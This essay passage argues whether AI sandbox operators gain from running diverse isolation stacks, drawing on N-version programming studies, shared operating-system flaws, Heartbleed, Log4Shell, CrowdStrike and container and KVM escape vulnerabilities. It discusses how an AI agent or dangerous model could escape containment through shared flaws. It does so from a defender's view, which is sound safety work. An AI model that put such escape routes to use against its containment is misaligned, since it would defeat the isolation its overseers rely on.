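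Suppose half of all attacks go through the kernel and half through the network, and the two layers fail independently within each type. If each layer fails against 9% of kernel attacks and 1% of network attacks, each fails 5% of the time on average and both fail together 0.41% of the time. Attackers who notice the weakness can raise that to 0.81% by using only kernel attacks. If one layer instead fails against 1% of kernel attacks and 9% of network attacks, both fail together only 0.09% of the time, and attackers gain nothing by switching methods. An operator choosing a second barrier should look for one that is good at stopping the attacks the first one misses, even if another product has a better average record.

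### The economics of failing together

In insurance and investment, spreading risk normally leaves the expected loss the same and only makes extreme losses rarer, so it appeals to people who will give something up to avoid a very bad year. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, proved a similar result for a firm that runs two software products instead of one. Their model includes attacks on each product and attacks on flaws that both share. If the products attract attacks at comparable rates, any firm that especially dislikes large losses of service should prefer to run both.

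A related working paper, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, finds that diversity also lowers the expected loss, so even a firm that cares only about the average would gain from it. This is consistent with the constant 0.5 in the ten-operator example, because that example counts breaches and the working paper counts the cost of lost service. That cost is higher when machines fail together because they have to wait for repair.

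Suppose a company has ten clusters of sandboxes and one team that can restore one cluster a day. If all ten run on one stack and it fails, the first cluster is out for one day and the last for ten, a total of 55 cluster-days. If a stack has a 5% chance of failing each year, the expected yearly loss is 2.75 cluster-days. With five clusters on each of two stacks it is about 1.5, and with ten stacks about 0.5. Using more stacks doesn't change the expected number of cluster failures, but it shortens the queue for repairs.

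How well this applies to AI containment depends on the harm. It fits a fleet of sandboxes that has to keep working. It fits separate companies less well because each has its own repair team, although they may all be waiting for the same maintainers to release a fix. It doesn't fit the escape of a dangerous model, because most of the harm comes with the first breach and a shorter queue doesn't help.

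Separate products can share flaws, which weakens the result. Chen and colleagues show that failures become more correlated as products share more flaws. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* therefore accounts for shared flaws when it looks for the best way to distribute software across a network. In the ten-operator example, applying β = 0.1 to the two stacks raises the chance of losing all ten operators from 0.25% to 0.7%.

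An uneven split also protects less than the number of products suggests. Neti and colleagues borrow a measure from ecology that gives more weight to common species. The 2011 figures they use put Windows on 91% of desktop computers and two other systems on 6% and 3%. By one version of the measure, those three systems are equivalent to about 1.2 equally popular ones. If only one of the ten sandbox operators left the original stack, the chance that at least nine would be breached together would still be 5%.

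Operators may not diversify enough even when they would benefit from it. According to the working paper, firms that count only the benefits of compatibility invest too much in identical software. Neti and colleagues found another obstacle that remains even when firms understand the risk. In their simplest game, two computers share a flaw, and each owner decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay to switch to the same alternative. Sharing a flaw costs more than switching, so the best outcome is for exactly one owner to switch. But each owner would prefer that the other switch, and if both do, they share a flaw again.

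If the penalty for switching is half the penalty for sharing software, and the owners can't coordinate, each stays with 75% probability at equilibrium. They end up on the same software 62.5% of the time. Even with no penalty for switching, they would still match half the time, so Neti and colleagues conclude that offering more choice isn't enough without some coordination over who uses what.

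## Whether independently written software fails independently

Two isolation stacks that each fail 5% of the time will fail together 0.25% of the time only if their failures are independent. In the 1980s, researchers tested whether programs written by different people fail independently, an assumption that designers of aircraft and railway systems were already relying on.

Those designers used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the technique was mostly used in safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one, but cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it.

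### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another.

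A program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimated that a real system might take about 20 years to encounter a million such unusual radar events.

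Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Failures overlapped far more in some pairs than in the average pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

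About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. Shared teaching doesn't explain the pattern either, since the common faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities.

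Extra versions still helped a great deal. The average program failed about 700 times in a million. Two successive barriers fail only if both do, so pairs of programs are the closest comparison. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together about 13 times in a million. That is about 50 times less often than one program, but if failures had been independent, it would have been about 1,900 times less often. In the beta-factor model, the observed rate for pairs corresponds to a β of about 2%.

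We can't apply that 2% to gVisor and Linux. The students' programs were at most about a thousand lines long and all solved the same problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The kind of mistake the students made is more likely to carry over. Two teams that implement the same system call can easily overlook the same special case, even if neither has seen the other's code.

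### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study, saying that Knight and Leveson had imposed no development standards, tested the programs too little and chosen too small a problem. Avizienis dismissed the work as a "casual programming process". He pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

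In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted the wrong thing. Independence depends on how often programs fail on the same input, which the UCLA papers didn't report. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes in unrelated parts of their code. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, so Knight and Leveson considered the six designs practically identical.

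Their best evidence came from a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which four universities produced 20 programs using a development method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. The study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three failed on 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement.

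The critics never produced a test in which the versions failed independently. But people have also read too much into Knight and Leveson's original result, from which the two concluded only that designers who assume independence will expect too much from diverse software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers, particularly in the United States, have often cited the result as a reason not to use diverse software.

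### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder to handle than others, even if their programmers never communicate, copy or share a teacher.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. The argument takes four steps:

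1. Pick a program and an input at random. The chance of failure is the average of θ(x), with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Call this E[θ].
2. Now pick two programs separately and give both the same known input. Whether the first fails says nothing about the second, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
3. In use, nobody knows in advance which input will come. The chance that both fail is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, or E[θ²].
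4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] equals E[θ]² plus the variance of θ.

This gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on anything else. A single program then fails 0.5% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail 0.0025% of the time. But when the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second has an even chance of failing too. Both therefore fail 0.25% of the time (1% × ½ × ½), which is 100 times the independent rate and only half the rate for a single program.

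Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they worked through distributions they thought plausible. In one, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Five programs that vote are then about 100 times more reliable than one, but they would be more than 100,000 times more reliable if they failed independently. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. They also showed that a low failure rate doesn't imply independence, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies from one input to another.

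Their model fits rival isolation products better than successive layers. gVisor's developers had to reproduce Linux's behaviour, including its awkward parts, so a request that is hard to handle safely in one is probably hard in the other. An attacker who tried that request against one company using gVisor and another using Linux containers would be running something like Knight and Leveson's experiment. But if gVisor sits in front of Linux on one machine, Linux receives the Sentry's calls instead of the agent's. That should weaken the link between their failures, though nobody has published a measurement of how much.

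Testing is unlikely to show whether independently written programs fail independently when they must be extremely reliable. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. By the same arithmetic, a limit of one failure in a billion demands would take about 4.6 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable.

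### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Inputs that are hard under method A may then be easy under method B, so each method gets its own difficulty function, and the same steps lead to:

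P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

As in Littlewood and Strigini's formula for two defences, the covariance can be negative, here when programs written with each method tend to handle the inputs that are hard for the other. Suppose that half the programs written with method A fail on 1% of inputs, and half of those written with method B fail on a different 1%. The average program still fails on 0.5% of inputs, but an A program and a B program never fail together, which is better than independence would give.

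Programs written with two methods that are equally reliable on average fail together no more often than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts, and usually less often. Negative covariance is rare. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived one". A different method may also be less reliable, and if its programs fail often enough, adding one protects less than adding a second program written with the better method.

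Isolation programs do differ in some of their methods. Linux is written mostly in C, while gVisor is written in Go and Firecracker in Rust, languages that rule out many memory errors. Some inputs that are dangerous for Linux should therefore be harmless to the other two. The protection is incomplete, since one of Firecracker's serious advisories in 2026 concerned a memory error. The choice of language also does little to prevent bugs caused by misunderstanding a specification.

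Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used separately written flight software on the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Developers of isolation software face a similar trade-off, because sharing components and bug reports removes flaws from each product but makes any remaining flaws more likely to be common to all of them.

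### An attacker chooses the input

All of these calculations weight inputs by how often they turn up in ordinary use, but an attacker can send a one-in-a-million input every time. Knight and Leveson published the number of joint failures for each of the 162 pairs that combined a Virginia program with an Irvine one. Those counts are enough to work out how the pairs would do against attackers who knew which of the million inputs made each program fail.

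| How inputs reach the two programs | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| One random input goes to both | About 11 times in a million, on average |
| An attacker picks one input for both | In 36 of the 162 pairs |
| An attacker picks a separate input for each | In 90 of the 162 pairs |

The last row is closest to AI containment because an attacker can use one flaw against gVisor and an unrelated one against the host kernel, or a different flaw against each company's product. The row isn't a forecast for sandboxes, though, because a wrong answer about radar isn't a security hole, and no attacker knows every flaw in a kernel.

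Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers showing that a second copy of the same software survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures depended on the exact state of the machine, and the second machine was in a slightly different state. An attacker can put both machines in the state that triggers the failure or keep trying, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence of security.

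How much two defences protect against an attacker depends largely on whether finding a flaw in one makes it easier to find a flaw in the other. Different code helps if the attacker has to start again, but it helps less if the same search method works on both.

### Flaws shared between operating systems

Security records give more direct evidence about kernels. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covering 11 server operating systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. They discarded vague, disputed and duplicate entries and sorted the remaining 2,270 vulnerabilities by hand. About a third were in kernels and only 1% in drivers.

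They then counted the flaws that each pair of systems shared. They repeated the count without flaws in bundled applications, most of which servers don't need, and then narrowed it further to flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network.

| Pair | All shared flaws | Without applications | Also exploitable remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 125 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 28 | 13 |
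| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| FreeBSD and Windows 2000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems from the same family share many flaws, while those from different families share very few. Of the 334 flaws recorded for Windows 2008, 282 also affected Windows 2003. Of the remotely exploitable flaws outside applications, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more.

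Garcia and colleagues point out that collecting a separate zero-day for each system also takes time, and a developer may fix the first one before the attacker finds the last.

The flaws that spread furthest were often in networking. One that affected six systems was in TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. The study notes that operating systems often reuse one another's networking code. A 2008 flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, is the only flaw outside applications that the study lists for both a Linux distribution and a version of Windows. The weakness was in how the DNS protocol itself worked, and teams that had never shared code had all implemented that protocol. Garcia and colleagues attribute the flaw to BIND, a widely used DNS program, but Windows has its own DNS server.

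These counts are probably too low. For the DNS flaw, the database listed five of the systems but linked to notices from three others. The database listed only five remotely exploitable kernel flaws shared by Debian and Red Hat, which both use the Linux kernel. The researchers attribute this to each distribution's changes to its kernel, but incomplete records could produce the same result. They also cite an analysis of 2,356 security notices in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor.

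For AI sandboxes, the column without applications is more useful than the one for remote attacks, because an agent is already running code on the machine. In that column, no recorded kernel flaw affected both Linux and Windows. This is good evidence that moving some sandboxes from Linux to Microsoft's software would reduce how many a single kernel flaw could open. The study doesn't cover hypervisors, and its data end in 2011, so it is weaker evidence for the same conclusion about KVM and Hyper-V. Both hypervisors also depend on the virtualisation features of the same processors. Airbus and Boeing put different processors in their redundant flight computers to guard against this kind of shared fault.

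Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor both drew on crosvm's code, so they probably resemble OpenBSD and FreeBSD, which also have a common ancestor. An operator who wants a product with different flaws should therefore check where its code came from before counting it as an alternative.

### Ethereum's separately written clients

Ethereum, a public blockchain, runs on thousands of computers whose owners choose among several programs, called clients, that were written separately to the same specification. Computers called validators use these clients to propose and vote on blocks of transactions, and a block becomes final once two-thirds of the voting power supports it. If a client used by more than a third of the voting power stops working, new blocks can't become final. A faulty client used by more than two-thirds could make an invalid chain final.

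On 4 December 2025, shortly after a network upgrade called Fusaka, nearly every computer running the Prysm client became overloaded. To check votes that referred to slightly old blocks, Prysm was repeatedly rebuilding past states of the blockchain. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that participation in voting fell to 75% and the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours. The drop roughly matches an estimate published by Binance that about 23% of validators ran Prysm before the incident. The other clients kept working, the network kept finalizing blocks, and users barely noticed. Operators fixed the problem by changing one setting and restarting.

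An earlier incident, on 11 and 12 May 2023, was worse. Votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Prysm had only about a third of the network, but participation fell to 40% on the first day and about 31% on the second. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes the first day and about an hour the next. A third client, Lighthouse, stayed up because it discarded those votes. The network recovered both times without anyone stepping in.

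Prysm's developers had wanted their client to keep track of many competing versions of the blockchain, in case the network split. Lighthouse kept working because its developers had made a different design decision. Prysm's developers admit that Lighthouse's choice was better during the incident, but say it would have caused trouble in a real split. Prysm and Teku had the same weakness, though they were written separately. This is much the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, since votes for old blocks were hard to handle and two of the three clients failed on them.

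Ethereum is the closest of these cases to a fleet of sandboxes at many companies, because independent operators run different products in live use. It suggests that diversity can keep most of a network working when one product fails, but that the benefit shrinks quickly when two fail together. Both incidents were accidents, though, and an attacker could have looked for a second input that overloaded Lighthouse. Ethereum is also designed to tolerate losing a quarter of its validators. If a quarter of AI sandboxes failed and one of them held a dangerous model, that model could escape even if all the others worked.

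People who leave a product after a failure tend to choose the one that held up. After the 2025 failure, Prysm's estimated share fell to 18%, and Offchain Labs warned that Lighthouse might now have more than 56% of the network, not far below the two-thirds at which one bug could make an invalid chain final. These figures are rough, because one of the main tools for estimating them shut down in 2025. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) reports the shutdown. AI developers who abandoned a breached sandbox would probably also move to the one that held up, leaving more of them exposed to the next flaw.

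## What shared flaws have done in the past

Ethereum's failures were accidents, and the network recovered from each within hours. Flaws in more widely used software have exposed many more machines, often to deliberate attack. That record looks worse if one counts exposed machines rather than breaches. A flaw exposes every machine on which an attacker could reach the faulty code, but it causes a breach only where someone attacks before the owner patches it. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the best-documented cases, exposed a large part of the internet but led to far fewer known breaches.

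### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that most secure websites depended on, announced a flaw that let anyone read parts of a server's memory over the internet. That memory could include passwords and the private key that proves a site's identity. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that the flaw had exposed 24–55% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular sites. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable.

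The range is wide because many sites fixed the flaw before anyone could scan them. Codenomicon, a security firm that found the flaw independently of Google, had suggested 66%, but that was just the combined market share of the two main web servers that used OpenSSL. Some sites running those servers probably used older versions of OpenSSL without the flaw or had removed the faulty feature.

All but five of the 100 most popular sites had fixed the flaw within 24 hours, and the rest within 48. Two days after the announcement, about 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, so between half and four-fifths of the exposed sites had already fixed it. Progress stalled after two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months later.

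Operators seem to have been slow to patch Heartbleed even when they knew about it. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues emailed half of the network operators who still had vulnerable servers and waited to email the other half. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. All 17 operators who answered a survey had already heard of Heartbleed. They usually explained that they didn't control the servers directly or had missed them in their own scans.

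Patching Heartbleed didn't complete the repair, because an attacker might already have copied a site's private key. Of the popular sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% patched within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificate, the file that ties the key to the site. One in seven of those kept the same key, so a stolen copy would still work with the new certificate. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that owners had yet to revoke more than 87% of vulnerable certificates after three weeks. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it patched its sandbox hosts but kept the credentials that an escaped agent could have read.

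There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from three research networks and a decoy server, and found no attempt to use the flaw until 21 and a half hours after it was announced. After that they counted 5,948 attempts, about two-thirds of them from a single public testing service, and seven attackers who succeeded against 12 machines. The worst bitcoin theft they describe took about $6,500 from customers of one exchange, who got it back. Careful attacks could still have happened outside the four places they monitored, and the researchers thought attackers had probably gone after popular sites before the mass scanning began.

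Sites that used other encryption software were safe. Six other popular libraries either handled the dangerous request correctly or didn't offer the feature. Microsoft's web server wasn't vulnerable either, but the researchers found 195 vulnerable sites that ran it, because a separate product in front of the server handled the encryption and contained the flaw.

Concentration also affected the repair, because a few large operators could fix many servers quickly. Ten networks, mostly hosting companies, held more than half of the vulnerable servers but less than 9% of all encrypted ones. Several of them took two weeks to patch, but when they did so at about the same time, the vulnerable share of the internet's encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

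### Log4Shell

Researchers could find most systems vulnerable to Heartbleed by scanning the internet from outside. Log4j, a free component that programs use to log their activity, was much harder to find. In December 2021 a flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The maintainers had accepted the faulty feature in 2013.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had recently been set up to study major computer security incidents, and Log4Shell was its first case. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) explains why owners couldn't find the component. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, and other developers had built those packages into their products, so Log4j could sit several levels down, where common scanning tools missed it. The volunteers who maintained it had no list of users, which is normal for open-source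 software. Many owners also had to wait for a vendor to update the product that contained it.

The maintainers released a fix on 10 December, a day after the flaw became public. Other researchers then found more flaws in the same code, and further fixes followed on 14, 18 and 28 December. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain for perhaps a decade or longer.

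Attackers tried to use the flaw. One company saw a spike in scanning within two hours of publication, and five days later Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second, though many scans came from researchers. Criminals used the flaw in several ransomware attacks. But the Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The Board was cautious about this finding because reporting was mostly voluntary and many organisations didn't collect the data.

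Some owners who couldn't upgrade blocked outbound traffic from vulnerable systems, filtered incoming requests or took machines off the network until a fix arrived. An egress proxy can similarly restrict outbound traffic from a sandbox with a known flaw until the flaw is fixed, provided the flaw doesn't also give the attacker control of the proxy.

AI developers who rent sandboxes could have the same difficulty finding a faulty component. A customer of Dreadnode might not think to check for a Firecracker advisory, because the Firecracker microVMs belong to Dreadnode's supplier, E2B. Firecracker in turn contains code that it shares with other virtual machine monitors.

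### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally caused the largest simultaneous computer failure of recent years. It sent customers an update to the rules that Falcon, its security program, uses to recognise attacks. Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, and the update crashed customers' Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The damage was far greater than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services. Similarly, an AI sandbox with a tiny share of the market could matter more than all its rivals if the leading laboratories use it for their most capable models.

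CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new rules, which required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of data, and the program, which supplied only 20. Falcon therefore read past the end of its list. Several layers of testing missed the mistake because they shared an assumption. The tool that approved new rules was built to expect 21 pieces of data, as the faulty definition was, and the earlier tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to look there.

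CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but that didn't restore the machines that had already crashed, many of which needed manual repair. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS never used the faulty file, so companies that also ran those systems could keep using them.

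The CrowdStrike outage complicates the case for a single well-maintained stack, because quick, uniform updates are much of its appeal. Updating every sandbox host at once closes a known flaw as fast as possible, but it also lets one bad update stop the whole fleet. CrowdStrike responded by releasing such updates in stages, pausing after each to look for problems, and letting customers choose when to install them. When the update is a security fix, each pause leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer. An operator with two isolation stacks gets a crude form of staging automatically, since a bad gVisor update can't stop the Firecracker hosts.

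For AI containment, an update that quietly weakened isolation on every host would be much more dangerous than one that crashed them, because an agent can't escape from a stopped host. A staged release would catch the problem only if the operator tested the isolation at each stage instead of just checking that the machines were still running.

### Flaws in the isolation stack

The software beneath AI sandboxes has also had shared flaws. The table shows which sandbox designs each group of flaws could breach by itself. Some entries are inferences from how the designs work, because Red Hat tested the kernel flaw on only some of them.

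| Flaw | Ordinary containers | gVisor | MicroVMs on KVM | Sandboxes on Hyper-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc, 2019, 2024 and 2025 | Exposed, unless another control held | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |
| Linux kernel, CVE-2026-31431 | Exposed | Probably not | Held in a test | Host not exposed |
| KVM, CVE-2026-53359 | Not directly | Not directly | Exposed, depending on settings | Not exposed |

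The runc flaws all let a hostile container take control of its host. gVisor and Kata Containers were less exposed because they create sandboxes with their own programs instead of runc. But hosts that run gVisor usually run some ordinary containers too, so they still need the fixes.

Switching to another container runtime was much less useful. Sarai (2019), writing for runc's maintainers in *CVE-2019-5736*, reported that LXC, a separately written runtime, had a similar flaw that was harder to exploit. Apache Mesos's developers said their system was vulnerable too, and Sarai thought most runtimes probably were. systemd-nspawn appeared to be safe because it entered running containers by a different method.

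According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), runc and two rival runtimes, crun and youki, were also understood to have similar flaws in 2025. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm*, the advisory for one of that year's three runc flaws, calls that flaw "a fairly easy-to-make logic bug". The three programs are written mainly in Go, C and Rust respectively, so using different languages didn't prevent the problem. All three teams had to carry out the same awkward step on Linux and seem to have got it wrong, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

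Some users of runc were safe because another control stopped the attack. In 2019, correctly configured user namespaces, which make the administrator account inside a container an ordinary account outside it, stopped the attack. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, didn't stop it with its default settings. On Fedora, a similar feature called SELinux protected containers started with two of the available packages but not those started with a third, which gave its containers the wrong label. Administrators therefore couldn't tell whether SELinux would help just from knowing it was on. For the 2025 flaw in OSV's advisory, running runc itself from an ordinary account completely prevented the attacker from gaining extra privileges.

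MicroVMs can contain some of the same code as ordinary containers. In 2019, the Kata Containers team had to check whether its product was vulnerable to CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runc, because Kata's agent used runc's library (Whaley, *runc CVE-2019-5736*). That agent runs inside the virtual machine, so a breakout there should have reached only the guest, but the team still released a fix.

The kernel flaw of April 2026, CVE-2026-31431, was in Linux's cryptographic code. It let an ordinary program corrupt the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Containers on one host can share those copies, so code in one container could damage another or take over the machine. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) lists affected Siemens industrial controllers as well as Linux itself. The controllers are another example of a product with a shared component that its owner might not expect.

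Red Hat tested this flaw on three sandboxes that ran the same coding agent. The first used NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts an agent's file access, system calls and network traffic but shares the host's kernel. The second used a Kata microVM, and the third ran OpenShell inside one. The testers also tried to send secrets out over the network.

| Attack | OpenShell alone | Kata alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
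| Kernel flaw | Host compromised | Blocked | Blocked |
| Secrets sent over the network | Blocked | Secrets leaked | Blocked |

Kata held because the agent's program was using the guest's kernel instead of the host's, and because Kata's way of giving the guest its files kept the corruption from spreading. OpenShell's network proxy ran on the same kernel as its sandbox, so an attacker who corrupted that kernel could have disabled the proxy as well. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product and chose two attacks that suit the combination, so the test is weak evidence of how often both layers would fail together. It does show the value of a second layer that covers a different kind of attack.

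Red Hat didn't include gVisor. Code in gVisor should have been safe unless the Sentry used the faulty part of the host kernel on its behalf, which it has little reason to do. In 2020, Google Cloud told customers that an earlier kernel flaw didn't affect pods running in its gVisor service, but still advised them to upgrade to protect the system containers on the same machines.

The KVM flaw disclosed in July 2026 threatened the layer that had held in Red Hat's test. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* places the flaw in KVM's shadow paging, part of the code that manages a guest's memory on Intel and AMD processors, and says it could crash the host or let code escape from the guest to the host. An attacker needed administrator privileges inside the guest. That requirement is a real obstacle on an ordinary server, but it offers less protection in a microVM built for an agent, because the agent may have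 those privileges so that it can install software.

Some microVMs on KVM were more exposed than others. KVM now uses shadow paging mainly when a guest runs its own virtual machines, so operators who forbade nested virtual machines probably exposed much less of the faulty code. Arm machines don't use that part of KVM. The flaw affected both Intel and AMD machines, so switching between them wouldn't have helped. Azure's Hyper-V sandboxes weren't exposed, because Microsoft wrote its hypervisor separately. Containers and gVisor sandboxes in rented virtual machines were exposed only indirectly, because code inside them would first have had to take over the guest.

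Two weeks later, KVM's developers fixed another escape flaw, CVE-2026-64561. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes it as a separate mistake in the same broad area of KVM. Two escapes in one summer suggest that the MIT lecture notes' rate of less than one a year is out of date.

### How long the fixes took

Maintainers often tell vendors about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the fix is ready when attackers learn what to look for. For the 2019 runc flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736 runc* (2019) dates the company's first entry to 10 January. Sarai published the patch on 11 February and scheduled the release of working attack code for a week later, so that vendors could test their fixes against it. But in late February, Pivotal's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) still listed fixes in progress for three versions of its application platform.

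Vendors heard about the three new runc flaws on 16 October 2025, almost three weeks before *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced them publicly. Ubuntu's fixes, in *USN-7851-1* (2025), are dated 4 November, the day before the announcement, so its users could install them as soon as they heard about the flaws.

Operators may not install a fix even when one is available. The maintainers fixed the 2024 runc flaw on 31 January, and iTnews' *Containers inherit breakout bugs in Linux tools* quotes their warning that there was no general workaround other than to run only trusted images and avoid one runc command. In April, Orca, a security company that sells tools for finding such problems, reported finding the flaw in 60% of cloud environments (Nisimi, 2024, *‘Leaky Vessels’ Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments*). That doesn't mean 60% of containers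 were vulnerable, because a single unpatched machine is enough for an environment to be counted.

Some fixes have also contributed to later flaws. LWN reports that a response to an earlier runc breakout helped make the 2024 flaw possible. Ubuntu attributes one of the 2025 flaws to an incomplete fix from 2019. Repeated repair has made runc harder to attack in some ways, but it hasn't steadily eliminated flaws.

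The first of the two kernel-level flaws of 2026, CVE-2026-31431, appeared in a public record on 22 April, with a fix. By 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency had listed it as a flaw that attackers were using. Underhill (2026), in *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems*, reported that KVM's developers had fixed the second, CVE-2026-53359, in June. Its details came out only on 7 July. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said there was a public demonstration of the flaw but no known use by attackers. It advised administrators to check their own vendor's notices, because some vendors might not have delivered the fix even though it was in the main version of Linux.

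Large cloud providers may have installed the KVM fix before the flaw became public. A smaller company that hosts its own Firecracker sandboxes would normally have to wait for its Linux vendor's patch and then restart its hosts. With the second KVM flaw, it would have had to do this twice in one summer.

### How well the three positions fit

Heartbleed and CrowdStrike support the case for diversity, because systems running different software escaped those failures completely. The runc flaws suggest that an alternative may not help if it works in much the same way. An operator who replaced runc with crun would still have had a similar flaw in 2025, while one who moved to gVisor or a microVM would have avoided it because those sandboxes work differently. On this evidence, splitting a fleet between KVM and Hyper-V is worth much more than splitting it between two container runtimes.

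Heavy use did not expose these flaws early, though the case for one well-defended stack rests partly on the idea that it will. Heartbleed was found after two years, Log4Shell after eight, and the first KVM flaw after sixteen. Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have caught Heartbleed, but OpenSSL received almost no support although most websites relied on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused security review could have caught Log4Shell in 2013 if the volunteers had been able to get one.

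Advocates of concentration can fairly reply that nobody was looking for flaws in that shared software. Google has since started paying people to find them, including $250,000 for the KVM flaw (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). Such rewards are easier to fund for one hypervisor than for five. A less popular hypervisor might also contain flaws just as old that nobody has been paid to find.

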